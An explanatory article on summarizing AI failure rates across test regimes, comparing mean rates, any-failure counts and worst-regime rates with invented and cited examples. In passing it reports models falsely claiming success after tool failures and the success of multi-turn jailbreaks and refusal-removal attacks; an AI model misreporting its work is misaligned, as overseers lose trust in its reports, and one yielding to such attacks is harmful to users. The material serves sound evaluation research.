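# Summarizing AI failure rates across test regimes: the mean rate and the number of regimes with any failure

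## Regimes, realized failure rates and the two summary numbers

A benchmark for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a set of test prompts and a rule for grading the system's outputs. Many benchmarks test a system under several sets of conditions, such as plain requests and requests under pressure, single questions and long conversations, or English and other languages. Each set of conditions has its own failure rate. Readers comparing systems rarely want eight or twenty rates for each, so evaluators reduce the rates to one or two numbers.

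Two simple ways to summarize a system's failure rates across test regimes are the mean failure rate, which averages the rates over all the regimes, and the any-failure count, which is the number of regimes in which the system failed at least once. Both appear in published evaluations under various names. The two measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### Regimes, prompts, runs and failures

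A regime is one set of test conditions under which evaluators run a group of prompts. The conditions include the type of request, the pressure a simulated user applies, the number of turns in the conversation, the language, and the tools the system can use. Changing any of these creates a different regime. Many papers use "condition", "track" or "category" instead, but *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses "regime" in much this sense for single-turn benchmarks, multi-turn dialogue and adversarial attacks on AI agents.

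A prompt is the input, which can be a question, a task, or the starting state of a simulated environment. A run is one generation or episode that the system produces for one prompt, whether a single reply or a long sequence of actions with tools. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) writes the output of a run as $A$ and defines a function $\text{fail}(A)$ that equals 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 if it does not. Each run gets a single value regardless of its length, and a failure rate is an average of these values.

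Evaluators also choose how many times to run each prompt. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, uses one run per system configuration and task. Other designs repeat each prompt because most language models generate text partly at random, so a model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time.

The failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. In *WingBench* (2026), AI agents search for better wing designs, and each evaluation request runs a design through a flow simulation at three speeds. An audit of 3,845 requests found that 20.8% of the simulation attempts failed, while 31.9% of the requests contained at least one failed attempt. Both percentages describe the same timeouts and execution faults in engineering software, so neither measures safety. If failures at the three speeds had been independent, about half of the requests would have contained at least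 one. The observed share was lower because failures tended to occur in the same requests.

A failure is a run that the benchmark's stated criterion marks as unacceptable, so the failure rate depends on the choice of criterion. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) had a language model score 904 scenarios from 1 to 5 and set the pass mark at 4, so a score of 3, "borderline" on its scale, counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats the choice more explicitly, with three nested definitions: harmful outputs only; harmful outputs plus any other non-refusal; and both of these plus gibberish. For the same system, each wider definition gives a failure rate at least as high as the narrower one.

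### The realized rate and the probability behind it

The realized failure rate of a regime is the number of failures evaluators observed in it divided by the number of runs they made. It describes a completed test and estimates the underlying failure probability, which is the unknown chance of failure for a stated system, regime and grader. These need to be stated because the rate depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that a change in any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same.

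An underlying failure probability can refer either to the questions in a benchmark or to the wider universe of similar questions, and a benchmark report should state which. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the first "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the second "generalized accuracy". Both are unknown quantities with confidence intervals, because even a rerun of identical questions can produce different results. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also has to allow for the choice of questions.

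The gap between the realized rate and the underlying probability is easiest to see when the realized rate is zero. Suppose that runs are independent and that each fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A system with a true failure probability of 4% has about a 36% chance of showing no failures in 25 runs. At a true probability of 2%, the chance is about 60%. When failures are rare, larger tests only slowly narrow the gap between the realized and true failure rates. Kaur compares two hypothetical systems on a benchmark of 520 prompts, one with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other with half that rate. A result with no harms is 0.77 times as likely from the worse system as from the better one, so it provides hardly any evidence about which system is which.

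Medical researchers met this problem earlier. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, lists two questions to ask when a trial reports no adverse events: how thorough were the methods for detecting them, and how many patients did the researchers follow, for how long? Detecting no adverse events does not show that a treatment causes none. Some AI evaluators now report zeros with similar caution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of very rare errors by language models, reports a failure rate interval of 0 to 5.30 in a million, instead of zero, for pairs of a model and a problem template with no observed failures.

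The remaining uncertainty matters more when a system is used at a larger scale. Because evaluation sets are often many orders of magnitude smaller than deployment, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats a behavior that never occurs in testing as still possible in use. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would have no failures in 200 independent runs about 82% of the time, but it would fail about a thousand times over a million similar queries.

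### The two summary numbers

Let a benchmark have $R$ regimes, numbered $r = 1, \dots, R$. In regime $r$ the evaluators make $n_r$ runs and observe $k_r$ failures, so the realized failure rate there is $k_r/n_r$. The mean failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{k_r}{n_r},$$

and the any-failure count is

$$\#\{\,r : k_r > 0\,\},$$

the number of regimes with $k_r$ above zero. The mean lies between 0 and 1 and the count is a whole number between 0 and $R$. The mean gives every regime equal weight, however many runs it contains; the alternative, the pooled failure rate, divides all failures by all runs. The count depends on the number of prompts as well as on the system, since more runs give each regime more chances to produce a failure. A third figure, the worst-regime rate, is the highest value of $k_r/n_r$ and is useful beside the other two.

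Developers already publish averages of this kind. For Claude Opus 4.1, a language model, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives the rate of harmless responses to requests that violate its usage policy: 98.45% in the standard thinking mode and 99.06% in the extended one, with an overall figure of 98.76%. If the two modes count as two regimes, the realized failure rates are 1.55% and 0.94%, and their equal-weight mean agrees with the overall figure after rounding. (A pooled rate would agree too if both modes had the same number of runs.)

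In the benchmark *AppSci-Bench* (2026), language models build agents for applied science. A simulated business user puts the agents under scripted pressure, for instance by asking them to skip validation. The agents committed at least one violation in each of the seven tasks, so the any-failure count is 7 of 7 if each task is a regime. Only 24 pressure tests were scorable, an average of between three and four per task, which makes this a stronger result than it would be with hundreds of tests per task.

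### An invented example with four models

The following invented example has 8 regimes of 25 prompts each, with one run per prompt, for a total of 200 runs per model. Because the regimes are the same size, the mean failure rate across regimes equals the pooled failure rate.

| Invented model | Failures in regimes 1 to 8 | Mean failure rate | Any-failure count | Worst-regime rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
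| A | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5% | 1 of 8 | 40% |
| B | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5% | 8 of 8 | 8% |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5% | 3 of 8 | 4% |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 of 8 | 0% |

Invented model A has a realized failure rate of 10/25, or 40%, in regime 1 and zero in the other seven regimes, so its mean rate is 40% divided by 8, or 5%. Invented model B also fails 10 times in 200 runs and has the same mean, but it fails at least once in every regime. The two models differ in concentration, the extent to which failures gather in a few regimes or prompts instead of spreading evenly. Their means are equal despite this difference, but their counts of regimes with any failure are 1 and 8, the largest possible gap between two models that both fail.

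The ranking of invented models A and C depends on which summary number is used. C has the lower mean failure rate, at 1.5% against 5%, but A failed in only one regime, while C failed in three. A user whose work falls entirely within regime 1 has good reason to avoid A, which failed in two out of five runs there. A developer who can keep the system out of regime 1 may find A attractive, because it had no failures in 175 runs across the other seven regimes.

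The caution about zeros applies to that last inference and to any praise of invented model D. If D had an underlying failure probability of 1% in every regime and its runs were independent, it would still have about a 13% chance of finishing all 200 runs without a failure. Its mean of 0% and count of 0 of 8 regimes correctly describe the test, but they are consistent with a range of failure probabilities, some of which would matter a good deal to a service with many users.

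### Single-turn and multi-turn testing as two regimes

Current safety testing most often contrasts regimes by the number of turns. A single-turn test has one prompt and one response. In a multi-turn test the conversation continues, and an attacker whose first request fails can rephrase it, split it into parts or build up to it gradually.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models in both regimes for the technology company Cisco. Cisco sells a security product, Cisco AI Defense, and presents the findings as a way to inform it. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks. A successful attack counted as a failure. The table lists four models that show the range of results, and its means are simple averages of the two published rates.

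| Model | Single-turn failure rate | Multi-turn failure rate | Mean failure rate | Any-failure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 6.7% | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13.7% | 2 of 2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 21.0% | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 45.7% | 2 of 2 |

GPT-5.4 failed about nine times as often under multi-turn attack as on single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a high single-turn failure rate but the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 ranks ahead of Nova 2 Lite on the mean rate, but a buyer worried mainly about persistent attackers would prefer Nova 2 Lite. The any-failure count doesn't distinguish between the models, because all 15 failed at least once in both regimes and therefore score 2 of 2.

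Conley and Chang warn against reading these rates as real-world frequencies. They drew on prompt banks that Cisco's team had deliberately filled with effective attacks, and they tested base models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. The multi-turn attacks also shared conversations, at nearly five attacks per conversation, so the 6,986 results probably carry less information than the same number of separate conversations would.

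Research outside the security industry also finds that model rankings and failure rates can change between regimes. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the model GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single-turn requests and first in multi-turn conversations. When regimes differ in pressure instead of length, results can be closer to those of invented model A. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examines what models report after a tool has visibly failed. When the prompt forced a choice, three models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of baseline cases. They almost never did so under neutral prompts, urgency or a hint at the expected answer.

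Such a contrast does not show what caused it. The forced-choice prompts in that study used different scenarios from the neutral ones, so the scenarios may account for part of the difference. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests crisis support, multi-turn tasks scored 0.685 on average and single-turn tasks 0.742, but the multi-turn tasks may have been harder or had stricter grading rules. The cause can be disputed even when a gap is large and repeated. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an average performance drop of 39% across six generation tasks when simulated users revealed their requirements over several turns, and attributes much of it to models becoming unreliable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it, because rewriting the users'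 input recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

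## What the mean failure rate measures and what it hides

The usual argument for the mean failure rate is that it estimates how often a system will fail in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculates the expected number of failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability. When failures come in clusters, the actual number varies more, but the formula still holds because expected values add up whether or not the runs are independent.

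In 1,000 uses spread evenly over the eight regimes, invented models A and B would each fail about 50 times, but all of A's failures would occur in the 125 uses in regime 1.

The calculation depends on three premises. Let $w_r$ be the share of real use that falls in regime $r$, $p_r$ the underlying failure probability there, and $c_r$ the average cost of a failure there. The expected cost of failures per use is

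$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r\,p_r\,c_r.$$

The mean failure rate replaces every $w_r$ with $1/R$, treats all $c_r$ as equal, and estimates $p_r$ with the observed rate $k_r/n_r$. It therefore estimates expected failures per use if the regimes are equally common in use, failures are about equally serious, and test prompts cause failures about as often as real ones. Each of these assumptions is often false, but evaluators can sometimes correct for the error.

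### How often each regime occurs in use

Reliability engineers call the frequencies of different demands on a system its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a language model needs one too, covering intents, languages, user expertise, document types and other circumstances. With this profile, evaluators can replace the mean's equal weights with measured ones and report a deployment-weighted failure rate, $\sum_r w_r k_r/n_r$.

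The choice of weights can matter a lot. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions, where it answered 90.9% and 55.2% correctly. The study then assumed three different shares for the harder set: 10%, 51.7% and 90%. With these shares, a simple weighted average of the two error rates is 12.7%, 27.6% and 41.2%, even though the model is the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly on the two sets, so its estimated reliability depended less on the mix. All three mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured how often users ask each kind of question.

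A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest regime rates. For invented model B, it is between 4% and 8% whatever the weights. For invented model A, it can be anywhere from 0% to 40%, so A's mean of 5% is a poor guide to how often A will fail for a particular user. The weights also determine how A compares with invented model C. A would fail less often in use than C if regime 1 were less than one-ninth as common as regimes 2 and 3 together.

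The weights are also uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates them from a log of past use and includes an interval for them in the final reliability claim, since a small log leaves the mix of uses unclear. Suppose one request in a log of 50 belongs to regime 1. The 95% confidence interval for that regime's share is about 0.05% to 10.6%. Even if A's 40% failure rate in regime 1 were exactly right, its expected failure rate in use could be from 0.02% to 4.3%.

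Reweighting also relies on assumptions that *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) sets out formally. The mix of cases may differ between the test and real use, but the chance of failure within each type of case must be the same in both. Every type of case that occurs in use must also have some chance of appearing in the test, because reweighting cannot supply a failure rate for a regime that evaluators left out.

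### Equal-weight and pooled rates

The pooled failure rate is a weighted average too, but its weights are the numbers of runs. It exceeds the equal-weight mean when the regimes with more runs also have higher failure rates:

$$\text{pooled rate}-\text{mean rate}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_r,\;k_r/n_r)}{\bar n}.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of runs per regime. The covariance is taken across regimes, so it is zero when every regime has the same number of runs. Pooling is right when the runs are a random sample of real use, because the run counts then reflect the operational profile. Often the counts reflect only the budget, the supply of prompts or the test procedure.

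Unequal run counts can reverse a ranking. In the table, invented models A and C have the same regime rates as before, but regimes 2 and 3 have ten times as many runs as the others.

| Invented model | Regime 1 (25 runs) | Regime 2 (250 runs) | Regime 3 (250 runs) | Regimes 4 to 8 (125 runs in total) | Mean failure rate | Pooled failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 1.5% |
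| C | 1 failure | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.5% | 3.2% |

C is better on the mean and A is better on the pooled rate, although neither model's behavior has changed. If the run counts also differed between the two models, one model could have the lower rate in every regime and still have the higher pooled rate. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, cannot happen with the equal-weight mean.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example of how far the rates can diverge. Nine models had to produce output in a specified data format, and an attempt failed if a validation program rejected it. These are format errors, and the units are models instead of regimes, but the arithmetic is the same. The pooled failure rate over 3,997 attempts was 28.2%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the pooled rate was 9.3%. The unweighted mean of the nine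 models' rates was 16.7%.

The pooled rates include 633 attempts under looser format rules, while the unweighted mean covers only attempts under the original rules. Verma's counts for the original rules alone give a pooled rate of 32.5%, about twice the unweighted mean of 16.7%. Without Haiku 4.5, both rates are 10.6%, so the whole gap comes from that model, which had both the highest failure rate and the most attempts.

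Part of the reason is that the test procedure gave failing models extra attempts. Each run had three steps, and a failed step could be retried up to three times. On the main set of questions, Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96 attempts per run, compared with 3.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. (Haiku 4.5 also had about twice as many runs as most of the other models.) Because of retries, the failure rate also depends on whether it is counted by attempt or by run. Counted by run, it is 2.6%, since 948 of the 973 runs eventually completed all three steps.

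### Failures with different costs

A mean failure rate counts a slightly rude reply and a dangerous medical instruction equally if the benchmark's criterion marks both as failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on rates of this kind, which give the share of outputs in one of two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

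The natural correction is to weight failures by severity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts a critical failure as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5, and sets a limit for each use on the weighted total per 1,000 requests. Suppose all 10 failures of invented model A are low in severity and all 3 failures of invented model C are critical. Over 200 runs each, A's weighted total is 5, or 25 per 1,000, and C's is 9, or 45 per 1,000. C therefore has the higher weighted total, although its mean failure rate is lower.

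The weights are hard to justify. This scale treats six low-severity failures as being as bad as one critical failure, which may be reasonable for a search tool but hardly for a system that can contribute to a death. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues judged that 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. They suggest borrowing scales from fields with longer experience, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. Where people disagree about the weights, evaluators can report the failure rate at each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights.

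Severity grades can also reveal events that a pass-or-fail criterion misses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the severity of AI agents' actions under attack. With one defense, the rate of successful attacks fell to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) reached severity level 4 because the agent used a different channel. A severity-weighted mean of the successful attacks would also have missed this episode, because it includes only attacks that the criterion counted as successful.

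### Test prompts and real prompts

Many safety tests are meant to be harder than ordinary use. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* reports error rates on conversations built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and warns that the rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying a failure rate from such a test by the number of daily queries would greatly overestimate the number of daily failures.

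A mean failure rate from a difficult test can still be useful for comparing models that faced the same prompts. To forecast failures in real use, evaluators also need to know how common such prompts are. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark failure rates with estimates of real-world prevalence, and show that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once prevalence is included.

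A more direct approach is to test on past conversations. Researchers keep the earlier messages of a real conversation and have an unreleased model write the next reply, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains. They use the share of bad replies as a forecast, which they can check against real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method beat estimates from deliberately challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. The advantage was less clear in categories where failure rates had changed by less than 1.5 times between models, where it beat the challenging prompts in only 2 of 5.

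This method draws its prompts from actual use, so its regime weights match that use. But it requires access to many private conversations, and past traffic may contain few examples of a new use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* adds that deployment records can contain little data on important groups of tasks and that users' feedback is selective. Outside evaluators usually have only public datasets, which are proxies whose relation to actual use still has to be shown.

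### Failures gathered in one regime

Even with the right weights, the mean failure rate can differ from the rate in every regime. *Failure-Transparent Agents*, the benchmark of what models report after a tool has failed, is an example. Its 100 scenarios are split evenly among five kinds of tool failure and among five prompt conditions: a neutral request, a hint at the expected answer, urgency, a forced choice, and pressure to conceal the failure. Each condition has different scenarios. The first three models tested responded twice to each scenario under ordinary instructions, for a total of 600 responses, or 120 per condition. Human annotators marked each false claim of success without seeing the models' names.

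The three models falsely claimed success in 28.5% of these responses, which is also the mean of the five condition rates because the conditions are equal in size. The rate was 85.0% with a forced choice and near zero in three other conditions. The rate under pressure to conceal was therefore at most 57.5%, and probably close to that, so none of the five conditions had a rate near the mean.

The benchmark's designers chose to split it equally among conditions. If users forced a choice in 1% of such situations and pressed for concealment in another 1%, and the failure rates in the other conditions were exactly zero, the models would falsely claim success about 1.4% of the time.

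The same study also shows where the mean works well. The researchers ran all 100 scenarios again with an added instruction to be transparent, and once more with a format that required the model to state its status, evidence, limitations and next action. The mean rate of false success for the same three models fell from 28.5% to 9.7% with the instruction and to 1.3% with the required format. The scenarios were identical each time, so a change in the mix of conditions cannot explain the fall.

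Failure rates can differ even more sharply with input length. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into computer code. The model gpt-oss:120b copied every list of 100 numbers perfectly, but no list of 300 or 500. If each length is a regime and a copy with any missing number counts as a failure, the model's failure rates are 0%, 100% and 100%, and the mean is 67%. That mean is too high for a user with lists of 100 numbers and too low for a user with lists of 300 or 500.

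Reporting failure rates by regime solves this problem when failures are concentrated in certain regimes, but failures can also be concentrated in a few prompts. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions. Each of the 15 worst questions led more than half of the models to make a high-risk error, and several questions had error rates above 60% when averaged across different ways of deploying the models. If every regime contains the same few dangerous questions, the regimes can have similar failure rates even though most prompts are safe. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found a similar pattern in mathematics, where failures were concentrated on particular values of the numbers in a problem. The pattern grew stronger with more samples per problem, which filtered out occasional random errors.

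The simplest remedy is to publish each regime's failure rate beside the mean. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, recommends breaking down failures by case and operating profile because two systems can have the same total score and fail in different ways. Separate rates also let readers apply their own weights, but they are less precise than the mean. With 25 runs and a failure probability of 5%, the rate in one regime has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the mean of eight such regimes. Some of the apparent concentration of failures in particular regimes will therefore be due to chance, and judging how much requires a statistical test.

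### When someone can choose the regime

A mean over regimes suits a user whose requests arrive in some fixed mix. For an attacker, who can try several regimes and stay with the one that works, the relevant figure is the worst-regime rate. Against invented model A, an attacker who finds regime 1 succeeds in 40% of attempts, even though the failure rate in the other seven regimes is zero.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measured how much the choice between average and worst-case harm matters. They tested seven defenses for models with public weights against five attacks designed to remove or bypass a model's refusals. They applied the defenses to eight models and gave each one a score from 0 to 1 that combines low harm with response quality and retained knowledge. They calculated the score once with the average harm over the five attacks and once with the maximum, leaving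 everything else the same. If each attack is a regime, this amounts to replacing a mean with a worst-regime rate.

| Defense | Score with average harm | Score with maximum harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 7% |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 | 43% |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 28% |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 58% |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 53% |
| No defense | 0.469 | 0.170 | 64% |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 41% |
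| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 14% |

LAT fell from fourth place to last among the defenses. It nearly eliminated harm under two of the attacks, which lowered its average, but left models highly vulnerable to two others. AMRA rose from last place to third, nearly level with RR, although its figures cover only seven of the eight models. INSEP ranked first on both measures. It is the researchers' own method, and its training included protection against one of the five attacks, but it still ranked first when they left that attack out of the average.

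The maximum discards a lot of information, since it ignores every regime but the worst. As a compromise, *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averages the worst $k$ results, for $k$ equal to 1, 3 and 5. With $k=1$ this is the worst-regime rate, and with $k=R$ it is the mean. For invented model A the three values are 40%, 13.3% and 8%, while for invented model B they are 8%, 6.7% and 5.6%. A's steep decline shows that its failures come from one regime.

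### Why the observed maximum is usually too high

The highest rate observed in a small test tends to overstate the true worst rate, because each observed rate depends partly on chance and the maximum is likely to come from a regime that had more failures than expected. Suppose a system has a 5% failure probability in all eight regimes, and evaluators make 25 independent runs in each. The highest observed rate will average about 11.8%, although the true worst rate is 5%. In about two-thirds of such tests, at least one regime will have an observed rate of 12% or more. With 250 runs per regime, the average maximum falls to about 7%.

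The bias grows with the number of regimes and shrinks with the number of runs in each. It is largest when the true rates are close together, because many regimes then have a chance of showing the highest rate. Invented model A has much less of this problem, because a regime with 10 failures in 25 runs is very unlikely to rank highest by luck when the other seven regimes have none. Verma treats the largest gaps between models as secondary results for the same reason, noting that they are "selected to be extreme".

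Evaluators can remove most of the bias by testing twice. They use the first set of runs to find the worst regime, then test that regime again with new prompts and report only the second rate. This rate is an unbiased estimate for the chosen regime, though it may be lower than the true worst rate if the first test picked the wrong one. The maximum can also be too low because it covers only the regimes in the benchmark, and an attacker may find a worse one outside it. Retesting does not fix this error.

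## What the count of regimes with any failure measures and what it hides

The argument for counting regimes with any failure is that one failure proves the system can fail in that regime, whereas no number of passes proves that it cannot. The proof does not depend on the mean's assumptions about how often regimes occur in use or how closely test prompts resemble real ones. It requires only that the run met the regime's conditions and that the grader was right to mark it as a failure.

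When a harm is severe, knowing that failure is possible can be enough reason to act. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* singles out high-stakes risks because even one failure can be catastrophic, and it describes standard testing as a search for any output that shows the undesired behavior. If a system gives usable instructions for a dangerous chemical in one test run, its developer has a reason to delay its release, whether the test had 25 runs or 500.

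Counting the regimes with failures, instead of just noting that a failure occurred somewhere, also assumes that failures in many regimes are worse than failures in few. This is often true. A developer could remove every observed failure of invented model A by blocking regime 1, but would have to work on all eight regimes to do the same for invented model B. The assumption is weaker when a single flaw causes the failures in several regimes, because one repair might fix them all.

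The most common objection is that the count doesn't reflect how often failures occur. It treats a regime with 10 failures in 25 runs the same as a regime with one. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues that the critical question for deployment is how often a failure occurs under realistic use, not whether it can occur. Severity only partly answers this objection. People accept a lower probability of failure when the harm is severe, but a catastrophic failure in one of every 25 uses is still far worse than the same failure in one of every million.

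The other main objection is that the count depends on how much testing evaluators did.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent runs with failure probability $p$ is one minus the chance of seeing none:

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Failure probability | 10 runs | 25 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
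| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 72.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The expected number of regimes with any failure is the sum of these chances, $\sum_r \left[1-(1-p_r)^{n_r}\right]$. For a system with a 1% chance of failure per run in all eight regimes, this number is 1.8 with 25 runs per regime, 5.1 with 100 and 7.9 with 500. The system's expected mean failure rate is 1% at every test size.

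A model with a failure probability of only 0.1% would have about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 2,006 independent single-turn runs. This helps explain why all 15 models in Cisco's tests failed in both regimes.

With one run per regime, the count is the number of failures, and dividing it by the number of regimes gives the mean failure rate. As the number of runs per regime grows, the count approaches the number of regimes in which failure is possible. Real tests fall between these extremes, so readers need to know the number of runs to interpret a count. This also gives developers an incentive to test less, because fewer runs can produce a lower count.

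The formula assumes independent runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calls this a practical approximation, because shared model state or temporary effects in the serving system can make repeated outputs resemble each other. If failures cluster, they usually fall in fewer regimes, so the expected count is lower than the formula gives.

Failure probability also varies among prompts within a regime. When each prompt has its own failure probability $p_i$ and evaluators run it once, the chance of at least one failure is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Suppose 25 prompts have an average failure probability of 4%. The chance of seeing a failure is 64% if they all have the same probability, but 100% if one prompt always fails and the other 24 never do. For a fixed set of prompts run once each, uneven probabilities with the same average can only raise the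 chance that the regime counts as failed.

### Five runs and 150 runs of the same prompts

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports the largest direct test of this dependence. It tested two small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organized by risk categories taken from policies and regulations. One evaluation had 5 runs per prompt and another had 150 new runs per prompt, for a total of nearly 1.8 million runs. An automated grader marked each response, and it agreed with a human grader, one of the two researchers, on 80% of a sample of 200 responses.

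The same formula applies to this experiment, although its units are prompts rather than regimes. The last column in the table shows the result, which is how many prompts would have failed at least once if every prompt had the same failure probability.

| Model | Runs per prompt | Failure rate | Prompts with any failure | Expected with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 7.50% | 771 | about 1,840 |
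| Qwen 2.5 7B | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 | 5,694 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 0.63% | 84 | about 180 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 150 | 0.63% | 290 | about 3,490 |

The failure rates hardly changed, while the number of prompts with any failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the failure rate, but a list of the prompts that can cause failures would have left out about half of those that the longer evaluation found for Qwen, and nearly three-quarters for Gemma.

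The counts were also far lower than they would have been if every prompt were equally likely to fail. In that case, 150 runs would have produced at least one failure on practically every prompt for Qwen, but 73% of the prompts had none. Failures were therefore concentrated in certain prompts. Prompts that failed at least once in the longer evaluation failed in about 28% of their runs for Qwen and 12% for Gemma.

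The two evaluations were separate, so a prompt could fail in the short one and pass every run of the long one. Seven prompts did this for Qwen and eight for Gemma. A prompt with a 0.5% failure probability has about a 47% chance of passing 150 runs, so some of these were probably rare failures that happened to show up in the short evaluation. Others may have been grading errors. Whether a prompt has "any failure" can change from one test to the next, even with 150 runs.

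Broadwater and Broadwater repeated the comparison for Qwen on 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark. The longer evaluation had 25 runs and included the first 5, so the number of prompts with any failure could not fall. Without a safety instruction, that number rose from 36 after 5 runs to 57 after 25, while the failure rate rose from 5.9% to 6.2%. With a basic safety instruction, the number of prompts with any failure rose from 4 to 6, even though the failure rate fell from 0.64% to 0.59%.

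These increases do not apply directly to regimes. A regime usually contains many prompts, so it is likely to have its first failure sooner than a single prompt does, and whether it counts as having any failure may stop changing after fewer runs per prompt.

### Correcting for unequal numbers of runs

When two tests differ in size, evaluators can calculate what the larger test's count would have been with fewer runs. Suppose a regime has $k$ failures in $n$ runs, and someone picks $m$ of those runs at random. The chance that the selection contains no failure is the number of ways to choose $m$ runs from the $n-k$ passes, divided by the number of ways to choose $m$ runs from all $n$. The expected count with $m$ runs per regime is therefore

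$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n_r-k_r}{m}}{\binom{n_r}{m}}\right].$$

If we keep a random 10 of each regime's 25 runs, a regime with one failure among the 25 adds 0.4 to the expected count of regimes with any failure, a regime with two adds 0.65, and a regime with ten adds 0.999.

| Invented model | Count with 25 runs per regime | Expected count with 10 runs per regime |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 |
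| B | 8 | 3.7 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

B's count falls by more than half because most of the regimes it includes had only one failure, while A's stays almost the same. If another evaluator ran a competing model 10 times per regime and found failures in four regimes, that four should be compared with B's 3.7, and the two models would look about equal.

The same formula works when regimes within one test have different numbers of runs. In the earlier variation on the invented example, regimes 2 and 3 had ten times as many runs as the others. Model C's count there is 3, but its expected count with 25 runs per regime is about 2.3.

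Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. They usually find more species when they catch more animals, so they compare surveys by the number of species expected in random subsamples of equal size. The species in a survey correspond to the regimes with failures, although a benchmark's regimes are known in advance and each has its own set of runs.

AI researchers know the formula as pass@k, from tests of programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) uses it to estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. The paper applies the formula to 200 attempts per problem, counting correct attempts instead of failures.

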